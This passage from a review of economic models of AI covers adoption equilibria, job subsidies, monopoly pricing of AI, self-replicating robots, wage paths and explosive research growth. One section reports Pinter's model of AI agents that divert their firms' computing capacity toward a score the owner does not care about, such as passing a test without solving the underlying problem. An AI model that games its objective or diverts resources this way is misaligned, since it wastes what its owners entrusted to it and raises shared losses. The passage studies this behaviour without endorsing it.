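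One of the paper's checks also fails because it compares an annual rate with a total. Wang and Wong report that productivity growth of 7.08% in their model matches a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7%. Their figure must be an annual average, since they also report a gain of about 103% over ten years. The forecast, as their introduction describes it, is for AI to add 7% to world GDP in total.

### When some AI and unbounded AI are both possible

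The conditions are easiest to see in the version of the model where unemployed people find jobs at a constant rate. Measured in years of the worker's output, the joint value of a job is

(1 − b) / (r + d + f × (1 − θ) − g)

The numerator is the worker's output minus b, the value of being unemployed. In the denominator, r is the interest rate, d is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, f is the rate at which unemployed people find work, and θ is the firm's bargaining share, the part of a new job's joint value that goes to the firm. A worker who can easily find another good job gains less from keeping this one, so a high f or a low θ reduces the value of the job. Productivity growth, g, raises that value.

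In the some-AI state, productivity eventually stops growing, so g is zero. In the unbounded-AI state, g is positive and jobs are worth more. Both states are possible if the value of replacing a worker lies between the values of a job in the two states. Firms then keep workers if they expect growth and replace them otherwise.

The table applies this condition to the calibrated values, with f at its level before AI. If employment stayed at 95%, productivity would grow by about 15% a year.

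| Firm's bargaining share (θ) | Value of a job without growth | Value of a job with growth | Value of replacement | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (calibrated) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.95 | Some AI |
| 95% | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.95 | Some AI or unbounded AI |
| 100% | 2.66 | 6.31 | 1.95 | Unbounded AI |

Both outcomes are possible only when firms' bargaining share is between about 94% and 98%. If firms and workers had equal bargaining shares, both outcomes would be possible only if replacing a worker with AI cost about 83% or 84% of the worker's output. The calibration sets this cost at 0.43%, based on American firms' spending on generative AI relative to their sales. That ratio is a poor measure of the cost of replacing a worker, since most sales still come from work that AI does not do.

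When job finding responds to firms' vacancies, Wang and Wong again find that both states are possible at a bargaining share of 95%. At 90%, the unbounded-AI state exists only if the cost of replacement exceeds 30% of output. Where both states are possible, current data could not show which one the economy was heading for.

### What breaks uniqueness in the unemployment model

Wang and Wong remove AI's effect on workers' productivity from this model and keep everything else, including AI's ability to learn from workers and replace them. The model then has only one long-run outcome, so slow job search and wage bargaining are not enough to produce several.

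With the productivity effect, each employed person helps improve an AI system that makes all other workers more productive. A firm deciding whether to keep a worker ignores this benefit to others. If firms expect rapid growth, they keep their workers, AI learns quickly and the economy grows as expected. If they expect stagnation, they replace their workers and AI stops improving. The mechanism resembles the one in the standard example with A at 1.8 or 3, except that the unpriced benefit comes from employing people rather than from producing AI.

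The remedy is therefore a subsidy for jobs exposed to AI, equal to the value of what AI learns from each worker. With the calibrated parameters, Wang and Wong estimate that the best subsidy would raise welfare by 26.6% at first and 52.1% after two decades. The subsidy is worthwhile even when only one long-run outcome is possible, because firms undervalue jobs in that case too.

Expectations can also affect the path to a given long-run state. In one example, two economies start with the same employment and AI capability, and both end up with some AI. In the more optimistic one, firms expect better AI and create more vacancies. More people find work, AI learns faster and the optimism proves justified. Employment and AI capability then oscillate on the way to their long-run levels. This example requires much more extreme assumptions than the calibration, namely that firms have all the bargaining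 power and that a 1% improvement in AI raises productivity by 6% instead of about 1.07%.

### When AI agents divert resources

A self-fulfilling outcome can also arise from the behaviour of AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give AI agents control of computing capacity. An agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score that the owner does not care about, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent may therefore divert some capacity from useful work to raising the score.

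Diversion raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's output. Such a loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. When other agents divert more, each agent expects its firm to keep less of its profit. Useful work then becomes less attractive, so the agent diverts more too.

Falling wages counteract this feedback. When agents do less useful work, firms want less labour, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI becomes more profitable. In Pinter's numerical example, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the feedback and the wage effect balance at three levels of diversion. The other figures in the table follow from the model's equations.

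| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI capacity diverted | 0.030 | 0.354 | 0.874 |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Expected output after losses | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable if agents keep revising their expectations to match the diversion they observe. Small errors then grow until the economy reaches low or high diversion. If the probability of a loss does not depend on diversion, the equilibrium is unique. The feedback also disappears if a common loss reduces the agents' scores by the same proportion as profits.

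It is unknown whether real economies are near this range. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates imply a single equilibrium with little diversion. This exercise makes the assumptions explicit but is not evidence about how AI agents behave.

### Why a monopoly over AI is not enough

A monopoly over AI lowers GDP, but it does not by itself create several equilibria. In Jackson and Kanik's monopoly model, one company makes all AI and anticipates how its hiring and output will affect wages. It hires fewer workers of both kinds than a competitive AI sector would.

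The profit can be calculated directly for the standard example. Let Z be the final-goods sector's substitutable bundle and N the number of complementary workers whom the monopolist hires. While final-goods firms use both AI and labour,

profit = (GDP / 3) × [2 − 1/Z − 1/(1 − N)]

For any N, the monopolist maximizes profit by hiring substitutable workers until Z reaches its maximum of 1 + (A/2)^2 × N. Hiring more complementary workers then raises AI revenue but also raises their wage. Wherever profit is positive, its logarithm is concave in N, so profit has a single peak and the monopolist has only one best plan.

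The onset threshold stays at 2, because the monopolist's first complementary worker adds to profit only if (A/2)^2 is above 1, the same condition as under competition. Completion comes later, because the monopolist is slower to draw substitutable workers out of final production.

| Standard example at A = 3 | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI output | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| GDP | 1.055 | 1.041 |
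| wS (and the price of AI) | 0.216 | 0.266 |
| wC | 0.487 | 0.401 |
| wF | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| wC/wS | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| Monopoly profit | 0 | 0.027 |
| Completion threshold without own use | 3.46 | 4.67 |

Monopoly narrows the wage gap mainly by keeping AI expensive, which protects substitutable workers from some of the competition. They still earn less than before AI. A tax on the monopolist's profit could not fully compensate them at this point, since they have lost 0.067 and the profit is only 0.027. Jackson and Kanik find that this shortfall is typical of the period just after onset, when wage losses grow faster than profit.

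Own use leaves the monopolist's allocation as open as it was under competition. The monopolist gives up p for each unit of AI it uses itself and pays wS for each substitutable worker it hires. As p = wS, its profit is

profit = wS × (AI output − substitutable bundle in the AI sector) − wC × N

Wages and profit here depend only on the size of the bundle, not on its mixture of people and AI. At A = 3, the monopolist's bundle is about 0.30 units, and adoption in final production is 47% if people do all of this work and 23% if AI does all of it.

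A monopoly can remove an equilibrium. Suppose again that productivity, A, is 1.8 when AI output is below 1 and 3 otherwise. A monopolist knows that it can raise productivity by making enough AI. At A = 3 it would prefer to make only 0.61 units, but then productivity would fall to 1.8 and it would make no profit. It therefore makes 1 unit and earns about 2% of GDP. Only the equilibrium with AI remains, although the economy is slightly less productive than it would be under competition.

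### When AI is imported and firms adopt it all at once

The effect of market power on prices depends on how firms adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a foreign company that sells AI to a country that makes none. Firms in one sector either adopt AI and stop employing unskilled workers, or keep their old technology. The displaced workers move to the country's other sector, which lowers wages there.

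When one firm adopts AI, wages fall, which makes workers cheaper and AI less attractive to other firms. This is the opposite of a self-fulfilling boom. Suppose that AI can do a worker's job for 0.30, and that the wage would be 0.33 if no firm adopted AI and 0.25 if all did. A firm would adopt AI if no others had, but would go back to using workers if all the others had adopted it. In the only stable outcome, just enough firms adopt AI to bring the wage to 0.30. If the firms are identical, this determines how many of them adopt AI but not which ones.

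Athey and Scott Morton concentrate on outcomes where every firm in the sector adopts. The AI supplier charges a fee for each unit of use and a fixed fee for access, and adoption lasts only if no firm could gain by going back to the old technology at the lower wages. The condition is

cost per unit with AI ≤ cost per unit with the old technology × [F / (F + access fee)]^(1/(e − 1))

where F is the firm's other fixed cost and e is the elasticity of substitution between the products of different firms. If the access fee equals F and e is 3, AI has to cut the cost per unit by at least 29%. A higher access fee therefore leaves room for only a lower usage fee.

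The supplier typically sets its fees at this limit, where firms are indifferent between adopting AI and not. Its pricing then determines whether universal adoption can last. Capping only one of the fees would lead the supplier to raise the other.

A higher price for AI protects displaced workers in Jackson and Kanik's economy, but it can hurt them in Athey and Scott Morton's. As long as all firms continue to use AI, a higher usage fee makes goods more expensive and sends more income abroad without bringing back any of the lost jobs. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because workers can lose when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up. However, this result compares outcomes at different prices, not several equilibria at the same price.

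| Mechanism | What is multiple | What selects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI and labour cost the same in both sectors (Jackson and Kanik, with own use) | Adoption intensities only | Small differences in cost between sectors |
| AI productivity rises with total AI output (standard example with A at 1.8 or 3) | Wages, prices and GDP, as well as adoption | Expectations, past policy, or a monopolist that takes the effect into account |
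| AI learns from workers and makes all of them more productive (Wang and Wong) | Employment, wages and productivity, for some parameter values | Firms' expectations of growth; with the calibrated values, only some AI is possible |
| Diversion by AI agents raises a risk that reduces profits but not agents' scores (Pinter) | Diversion, wages and output, for some parameter values | Agents' expectations of how much others divert |
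| One company makes all AI (Jackson and Kanik) | With own use, only the division of people and AI between sectors | The monopolist chooses output; small cost differences settle the division |
| Firms adopt imported AI completely or not at all (Athey and Scott Morton) | Which firms adopt, if identical firms adopt only in part | The foreign supplier's fees |

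## Accumulating machines that build machines

In Jackson and Kanik's economy, output grows only when technology, A, improves. But data centres and robots last, so if people save enough to keep adding to the stock of them, output can grow without any improvement in technology. Wages then depend largely on whether human labour still determines the cost of the next machine.

### The self-replication condition

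In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) study an economy that uses machine capital, robot services and education to make many consumption goods. Robot services include digital services such as AI. Firms use these services up at once, but the machine capital used to produce them lasts. Every sector combines machine capital with tasks, and either people or robots can do each task. They assume constant returns to scale, no technological progress and a fixed number of workers.

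The self-replication condition concerns only the sector that makes robot services. Suppose that robots do every task in that sector and that machine capital costs almost nothing to rent. Making one unit of robot services must then cost less than one unit of robot services. For a sector with a single task, the condition is

limit of c(η, 1/ν) as η approaches 0 < 1

where c is the cost of a unit of robot services, η is the rental price of machine capital and ν is the amount of the task that one unit of robot services can do. All these prices are in units of robot services.

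In Ray and Mookherjee's worked example, robot services come from a CES function with equal weights on machine capital and the task and an elasticity of substitution of 1/2. Each unit of the task yields at most 2 units of robot services, however much machine capital the sector has. One unit of robot services does ν units of the task, so it can yield at most 2ν units of robot services, and the condition holds if ν is above 1/2. With an elasticity of 1 or more, the condition holds for any positive ν, because enough machine capital can make up for having very little of the task.

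AI can also reproduce itself in Jackson and Kanik's CES economy, but there it normally needs complementary labour, which nobody can accumulate. Robots instead need machine capital, which becomes cheaper relative to labour as people save.

### Why robots stay cheap

The condition puts an upper limit on the price of robot services relative to the rental of machine capital. Let p be the price of robot services and q the cost of a unit of the task, both now in multiples of the machine rental. In the example, robot services cost ½ × (1 + √q)² to make. Robots can do the task for p/ν, so q cannot be higher than that, and

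p ≤ ½ × (1 + √(p/ν))²

When p is very large, the right-hand side is close to p/(2ν). If ν is above 1/2, this is less than p, so a very high price would violate the inequality. Robot makers could undercut it by using robots instead of people.

In the example, the limit on the price of robots also limits wages, because a worker who does one unit of the task cannot earn more than p/ν. The table gives the limits for three values of ν. The last column uses the example's production function for consumption goods, the square root of machine capital times tasks.

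| Robot productivity (ν) | Highest price of robot services, in machine rentals | Highest wage, in machine rentals | Highest wage, in consumption goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65.9 | 109.8 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

As people save, the wage rises until it reaches the limit, and then it stays there. More productive robots bring the limit down.

### From cheap robots to a vanishing labour share

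Cheap robots keep saving worthwhile. With ν = 2, robots can do the tasks needed to build machine capital, so a machine costs at most two rentals and earns at least half its price each period. If a tenth of it wears out, saving returns at least 40%. A household then goes on adding to its wealth if it values consumption in the next period at more than 1/1.4, or 71%, of consumption now. In general, Ray and Mookherjee require that for at least one group of households

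β × (1 − δ + 1/pK) > 1

where β is the value these households put on the next period relative to this one, δ is the share of machine capital that wears out, and pK is the highest price a machine can have, in rentals.

When both conditions hold, income per person grows without limit. Because the number of workers is limited, any sector that keeps growing must use robots for an ever larger share of its tasks. In the example with ν = 2 and one unit of labour, workers earn 1 machine rental in total, and the owners of K units of machine capital earn K machine rentals. Labour's share of income is 50% when K is 1, 10% when K is 9 and 1% when K is 99.

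Workers can protect labour's share of income by moving into industries that robots have not yet reached only if people spend enough on what those industries make. Ray and Mookherjee's economy has an endless list of goods, so such industries may always exist. But Ray and Mookherjee also assume that as people get richer, the share of spending on each good depends less and less on their income (asymptotically homothetic preferences). Each growing industry eventually becomes almost fully automated, so the share of spending on goods that still depend mainly on people falls towards zero, and so does labour's share of income.

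The result holds even if machine capital is a poor substitute for tasks in the industries that make consumption goods, so evidence that capital and labour are poor substitutes today is less reassuring than it may seem. The result also holds with technical progress if inventors find machines, robots and people equally easy to improve.

### What fails without each condition

| Condition | What can happen without it |
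|---|---|
| Self-replication | Robots become more expensive as wages rise, because making them still takes people. If machine capital and tasks are complements in every sector, labour keeps a positive share of income. |
| Patience | Households may stop adding to the capital stock, and growth may end. |
| Robots can do every task | Labour can keep a share of income, up to the share that people spend on goods needing human work. |
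| Extra skill in the same job becomes ever more costly | Workers may improve as fast as machines accumulate, so labour's share can hold up. |
| Spending patterns settle down | Spending can keep moving towards goods that robots do not yet make. |

In the worked example, nobody makes robots when ν is at or below 1/2. Saving then has diminishing returns, long-run growth stops and labour's share stays at 50%.

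Goods that always need people, such as live music, become ever more expensive compared with those that robots can make. Labour's share still goes to zero if customers respond by spending a falling share of their income on such goods. Trammell and Korinek give a case where it does not, in which machines reproduce themselves but consumption goods come from a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour. If the exponent on capital is 1/3 and the capital stock grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5% a year and labour keeps two thirds of what the consumption sector pays out. This is consistent with Ray and Mookherjee's result because all consumption goods need some human labour, so customers cannot switch to goods made without it.

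The condition on spending can fail in a similar way. In one of Ray and Mookherjee's examples, people spread their spending evenly over a list of goods that lengthens as they get richer, while robots take over production of only the first √n of n goods. With 100 goods, about 90% of spending goes to goods that people still help to make, and with 10,000 goods, about 99% does. Labour therefore keeps its share, even though robots eventually take over production of every good.

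Self-replication is the hardest of the conditions to check. It requires robots to do all the work of making robot services, including any physical work, without using up more than they produce. Ray and Mookherjee argue that "the technology is already upon us" and that only cost holds automation back. Their evidence is a 2016 essay and a 2017 newspaper report on AI that designs other AI, neither of which shows that machines can do the physical work.

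### Rising wages with a shrinking share

Total wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 12%, total wages double from 60 to 120.

In the worked example, wages stop rising at a limit because one person is always worth the same number of robots. No wage can rise without limit unless there are jobs where that number has no upper bound. These could be jobs where people become more valuable the fewer of them there are, as when a single human supervisor adds a great deal to a large team of robots, or a series of new occupations that each suit people better than the last. Ray and Mookherjee prove that if such jobs exist, every worker's wage grows without limit, provided that the cost of retraining for any occupation stays below some maximum and that people buy some of every good.

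In both cases labour's share goes to zero, so Ray and Mookherjee's theorem about shares gives little guidance on living standards. They also point out that automation may raise wages in the long run, because without robots the economy might stop growing.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

An older model predicts that wages fall. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a first draft on an internet mailing list, and the 2001 version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out the full argument. Its production function is

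output = A × labour^α × (other capital)^β × (ordinary computers)^γ

where A is now the general level of technology, and labour is the sum of people and of computers intelligent enough to do people's jobs.

At first such computers are too expensive to be worth buying. Ordinary computers complement human labour, and the wage rises in proportion to output per person. Computer prices keep falling, however, and at some point it pays to buy computers to do human jobs. Competition then makes the wage equal to the cost of using a computer for the same time:

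wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

The second term in the bracket accounts for the value a computer loses while its owner uses it. If the interest rate is constant and computer prices halve every two years, wages also halve every two years.

Hanson illustrates the effect on growth with α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year and the population grows by 1.5%. Before computers replace people, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because computers, which keep getting cheaper, now do the work people did, and investors can add more of them as fast as they like.

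The predicted fall in wages depends on computers being able to do every job. Suppose that customers insist on human service in some jobs, and that labour in these jobs has an exponent of 0.05, equivalent to a twentieth of output. Output still doubles every 27 months, but by the same formula wages double about every 28 months instead of halving every two years.

In another version, people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. Computers take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people concentrate on the rest. Wages still end up falling nearly as fast as computer prices if the advantage has an upper bound, but may keep rising if it does not. Ray and Mookherjee's condition for wages to grow without limit is much the same.

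### When automation outruns saving

Hanson's wages depend on the price of machines. In the model by Korinek and Suh, they depend on how many machines the economy has compared with the number of tasks that machines can do. Let K be the capital stock, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that capital can perform. Labour is scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

This means that each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Workers then do only the tasks that machines cannot do, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. As automation advances, capital spreads over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Once capital per automated task equals labour per remaining task, further automation sends some workers back to tasks that capital can also do. An extra worker then adds only as much output as an extra unit of capital, so the wage falls to capital's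 marginal product.

The threshold can come long before full automation, and wages can fall quickly as it approaches. It is reached when 50% of tasks are automated if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and at 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour. In the second case, if tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of 0.2), wages peak when about 83% of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85% from that peak by the time the threshold is reached.

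Saving, by contrast, raises the threshold by increasing the capital stock. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the threshold at 82%. The initial wage works out at 1.40, and the marginal product of capital beyond the threshold is 0.50, so crossing it leaves the wage 64% below its initial level.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages | Output |
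|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output | Grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Growth takes off earlier |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of difficult ones | Collapse, then grow again from around year 9 | Growth continues as capital accumulates |

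The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Their dates for AGI come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023 that it might take 5 to 20 years.

Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. With the same parameter values and an unlimited number of tasks, long-run wage growth is 2% a year if automation removes 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and reaches its maximum of 18% if it removes 9%. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth, and wages stop growing at the 18% rate of automation given earlier. A government that wanted the highest wage growth would therefore leave automation in the baseline AGI scenario alone until about year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have produced.

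### When physical work limits what AI can add

The models so far let machines take over every kind of work, or nearly every kind. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate work that needs a physical presence from work that can be done at a computer. Teaching a class or performing surgery counts as physical in this sense, even though it takes a lot of thought. One sector produces physical output P, the other produces intelligence output I, and total output is

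Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight on the physical sector. AI replaces people only in the intelligence sector, and workers move freely between the two.

The elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.6 in the baseline, so ρ is −2/3. If the weights are equal and both sectors start with an output of 1, total output is also 1. The total rises to 2.11 if intelligence output increases tenfold, and to 2.64 if it increases a hundredfold. With unlimited intelligence, the total would be 2.83. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

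In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall. Automation makes the intelligence sector more productive, which raises the value of physical work. It also moves workers into the physical sector, where each additional worker adds less output. With the baseline elasticities, wages rise as long as automation increases total output by a larger percentage than it increases the share of workers in physical jobs.

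This simulation holds the stocks of AI and physical capital constant. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation phase. Once AI does all intelligence work, everyone has a physical job, and more AI can only raise their wages. Wages keep rising but level off, for the same reason output does. If the two sectors' products were substitutes, wages could fall further during automation and then grow without limit afterward.

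No one has directly estimated the key elasticity. Kording and Marinescu borrow the figure of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing. They treat physical work as the bottleneck because robot prices have fallen much more slowly than AI prices. The price of generating text with AI has been halving about every six months. In 2021, an investment firm estimated that the average industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and would cost about $20,000 by 2025, a halving roughly every 13 years. This difference makes a bottleneck plausible for some time. The bottleneck would disappear if robots could eventually build physical capital and do physical work without people, as Ray and Mookherjee assume.

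### Why the wage predictions differ

Trammell and Korinek reach firm conclusions about growth and labour's share, but not about wages. According to the September 2025 revision of their review, wages may rise or fall.

| Economy | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Kanik, with own use | Substitutable wage falls towards zero, other wages rise | All income, as there is no capital |
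| Ray and Mookherjee, human advantage limited | Have a ceiling | Falls to zero |
| Ray and Mookherjee, human advantage unlimited | Rise without limit | Falls to zero |
| Hanson, computers can do every job | Rise, then fall with computer prices | Falls to zero |
| Hanson, some jobs only for people | Rise with output | Stays positive |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Fall to the marginal product of capital and stay there | Falls to zero |
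| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | Rise, then fall as automation advances | Stays positive |

The disagreement comes partly from whether a model has one kind of labour or several. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once people have saved enough to equip everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, but those whose skills are most like the newcomers' may lose. In Jackson and Kanik's model, substitutable workers lose in this way and cannot change occupation. In Ray and Mookherjee's, workers can retrain at a limited cost, so a rise in the highest wages can reach everyone.

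Saving determines how much capital each worker has to work with. If the capital stock in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario stayed at its initial level, the economy would reach the threshold after about 79 years, and wages would begin to fall before then.

However, extra capital does not always equip workers. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another that uses people and equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the second sector, leaving its workers with less equipment. If a third of that sector's income goes to equipment, wages there fall unless the sector's own technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

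Fixed factors such as land and energy explain most of the remaining difference. When capital and labour are the only inputs and are perfect substitutes, better robots raise the return on saving and leave the wage unchanged. Hanson's exponents sum to only 0.77, as though a fixed input received the other 23% of output. This keeps the return on saving from rising as computers become cheaper, so the wage falls instead. The fixed resource in Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario also means that the wage eventually falls to 0.14 instead of 0.50, because people stop adding to the capital stock when its marginal product has dropped to 0.14, just enough to cover their impatience and depreciation.

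It is uncertain how soon such limits would matter. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, half the share that Korinek and Suh use in their simulation. With a share of 5%, an economy with fully automated production and technology improving by 1% a year could still grow by 20% a year. If progress makes only capital more productive, wages in such an economy rise when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 20 and fall when it is above. Scarce land or energy would therefore lower wages in a growing economy only if machines were extremely close substitutes for people.

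## When AI that improves AI makes growth accelerate

Jackson and Kanik's model takes AI productivity, A, as given. Machines that build machines can make output grow even if A never changes. With research feedback, AI does research that raises A, and whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### The research equation

Models of this feedback usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

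dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is research effort. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If b is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A only doubles the speed, so the growth rate halves. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If l is 0.75, doubling E makes A rise 68% faster.

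With constant effort, growth slows down as A rises. Steady growth needs ever more effort, in such a way that

l × growth rate of effort = b × growth rate of A

Economists can therefore estimate l/b, the return to research, from past growth rates. If effort has grown by 50% a year and A by a steady 60%, l/b is 1.2.

AI changes the outcome because effort can now grow with A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on a constant stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = C × A. Putting this into the research equation and dividing by A gives

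growth rate of A = C^l × A^(l−b)

Growth accelerates if l/b is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

In the table, both paths start with A at 1, growing at 50% a year, and b is 0.5. The exponent l is 0.75 on the first path and 0.25 on the second.

| Year | A if l/b = 1.5 | Growth rate | A if l/b = 0.5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
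| 2 | 3.2 | 67% | 2.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 5.1 | 33% |
| 6 | 256 | 200% | 9.4 | 29% |
| 7 | 4,096 | 400% | 12.4 | 27% |
| 8 | Infinite | – | 16 | 25% |

On the first path, each sixteenfold rise in A takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite in year 8, a date called a singularity. AI does all the research on the second path too, but progress slows every year, so fully automating research is not enough for explosive growth.

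A ratio just above 1 may make little practical difference. If l were 0.51 instead of 0.75, growth would still accelerate, but the singularity would be 200 years away.

### Why a real explosion would have to slow down

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, and treats the singularity as a sign that the equation must stop holding before that date. One reason is that a singularity requires the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero.

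On the first path, the sixteenfold gains take four years, two years, one year, six months and then three months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run can currently take three months or more. If each sixteenfold gain needed a new run of that length, the equation would fail once A had grown about a millionfold. Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration once research is fast enough.

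Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A × log(A). If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every date. Equations with a constant exponent, like the one above, leave out this possibility, so they may overstate the chance of a singularity.

### Research sectors that help one another

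AI depends on other technologies besides software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an innovation network, in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better algorithms help engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing power and more research.

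We can combine the loops by listing everything that can build up, such as software, chip technology and the stock of computers. For each pair, we measure the percentage by which a 1% rise in one increases the speed at which the other builds up. These numbers form a matrix, and growth is explosive if its dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. This means that if all the stocks rise by 1% (or in some other suitable proportion), they build up more than 1% faster.

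Suppose that a 1% rise in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% rise in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. With only one sector, a 1% rise speeds up progress by (1 + l − b)%, which exceeds 1% when l/b is greater than 1.

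The economic loop can be added to a model with one technology and Cobb-Douglas functions. Let n be labour's share of output before automation and f the share of labour's tasks, in both production and research, that AI can do. Suppose that the economy adds 1% to its capital, including the computers that run AI. Output rises directly by 1 − n × (1 − f) percent. Research effort rises by f percent, which in the long run raises technology, and so output, by f × l/b percent. Each round of reinvestment yields more than the last if these two gains add up to more than 1%, that is, if

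f × l/b > n × (1 − f)

With a labour share of 60%, AI has to do 37.5% of tasks if l/b is 1, but only 13% if l/b is 4.

Davidson and colleagues' fuller model requires the same kinds of information: the labour share, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also puts the threshold at 13% when automation is equal in all sectors. The threshold is this low mainly because hardware research has suffered much less from diminishing returns than other research. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final production.

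The effect of automation on growth rises steeply near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate. In the one-technology version with l/b at 4, automating 7% of tasks doubles the growth rate and automating 12% raises it elevenfold.

In Davidson and colleagues' best-known result, a simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. They calibrate the model to trends in AI progress. They report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. They take the returns to research from earlier studies of industries and of language models.

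The simulation leaves out bottlenecks. Its Cobb-Douglas functions assume that adding AI work can always make up for human work staying constant. If human and AI tasks are harder to substitute for each other than this, each addition to the AI workforce raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is therefore a calculation of what the feedback loops could do without bottlenecks, and is a poor guide to when growth would accelerate.

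### When the remaining tasks hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, centre their model on the obstacle to accelerating growth. Production consists of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. They call these tasks weak links because output depends most on whichever is scarcest.

Suppose that ten tasks matter equally and that the elasticity is 0.5. If machines could do five of them in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the other five, output would rise fourfold. With nine tasks automated, output would rise a hundredfold, and it would become unlimited only if the tenth were automated too.

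A firm gives a task to machines when their productivity divided by their rental price is at least as high as workers' productivity divided by the wage. At the moment of switching, both cost the same, so the switch saves nothing, much as AI adds nothing to GDP at the onset threshold. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year. At 3 points a year, machines' relative cost on a task halves in about 23 years.

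Past growth has relied on automating more and more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed, even with the same improvements in machines. The estimate depends on an unusual source, ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they used to identify the tasks firms automated each year.

In their model of the future, automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Both results come from a preliminary version of the paper, dated March 2026. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that, in general, growth accelerates only once machines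 have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

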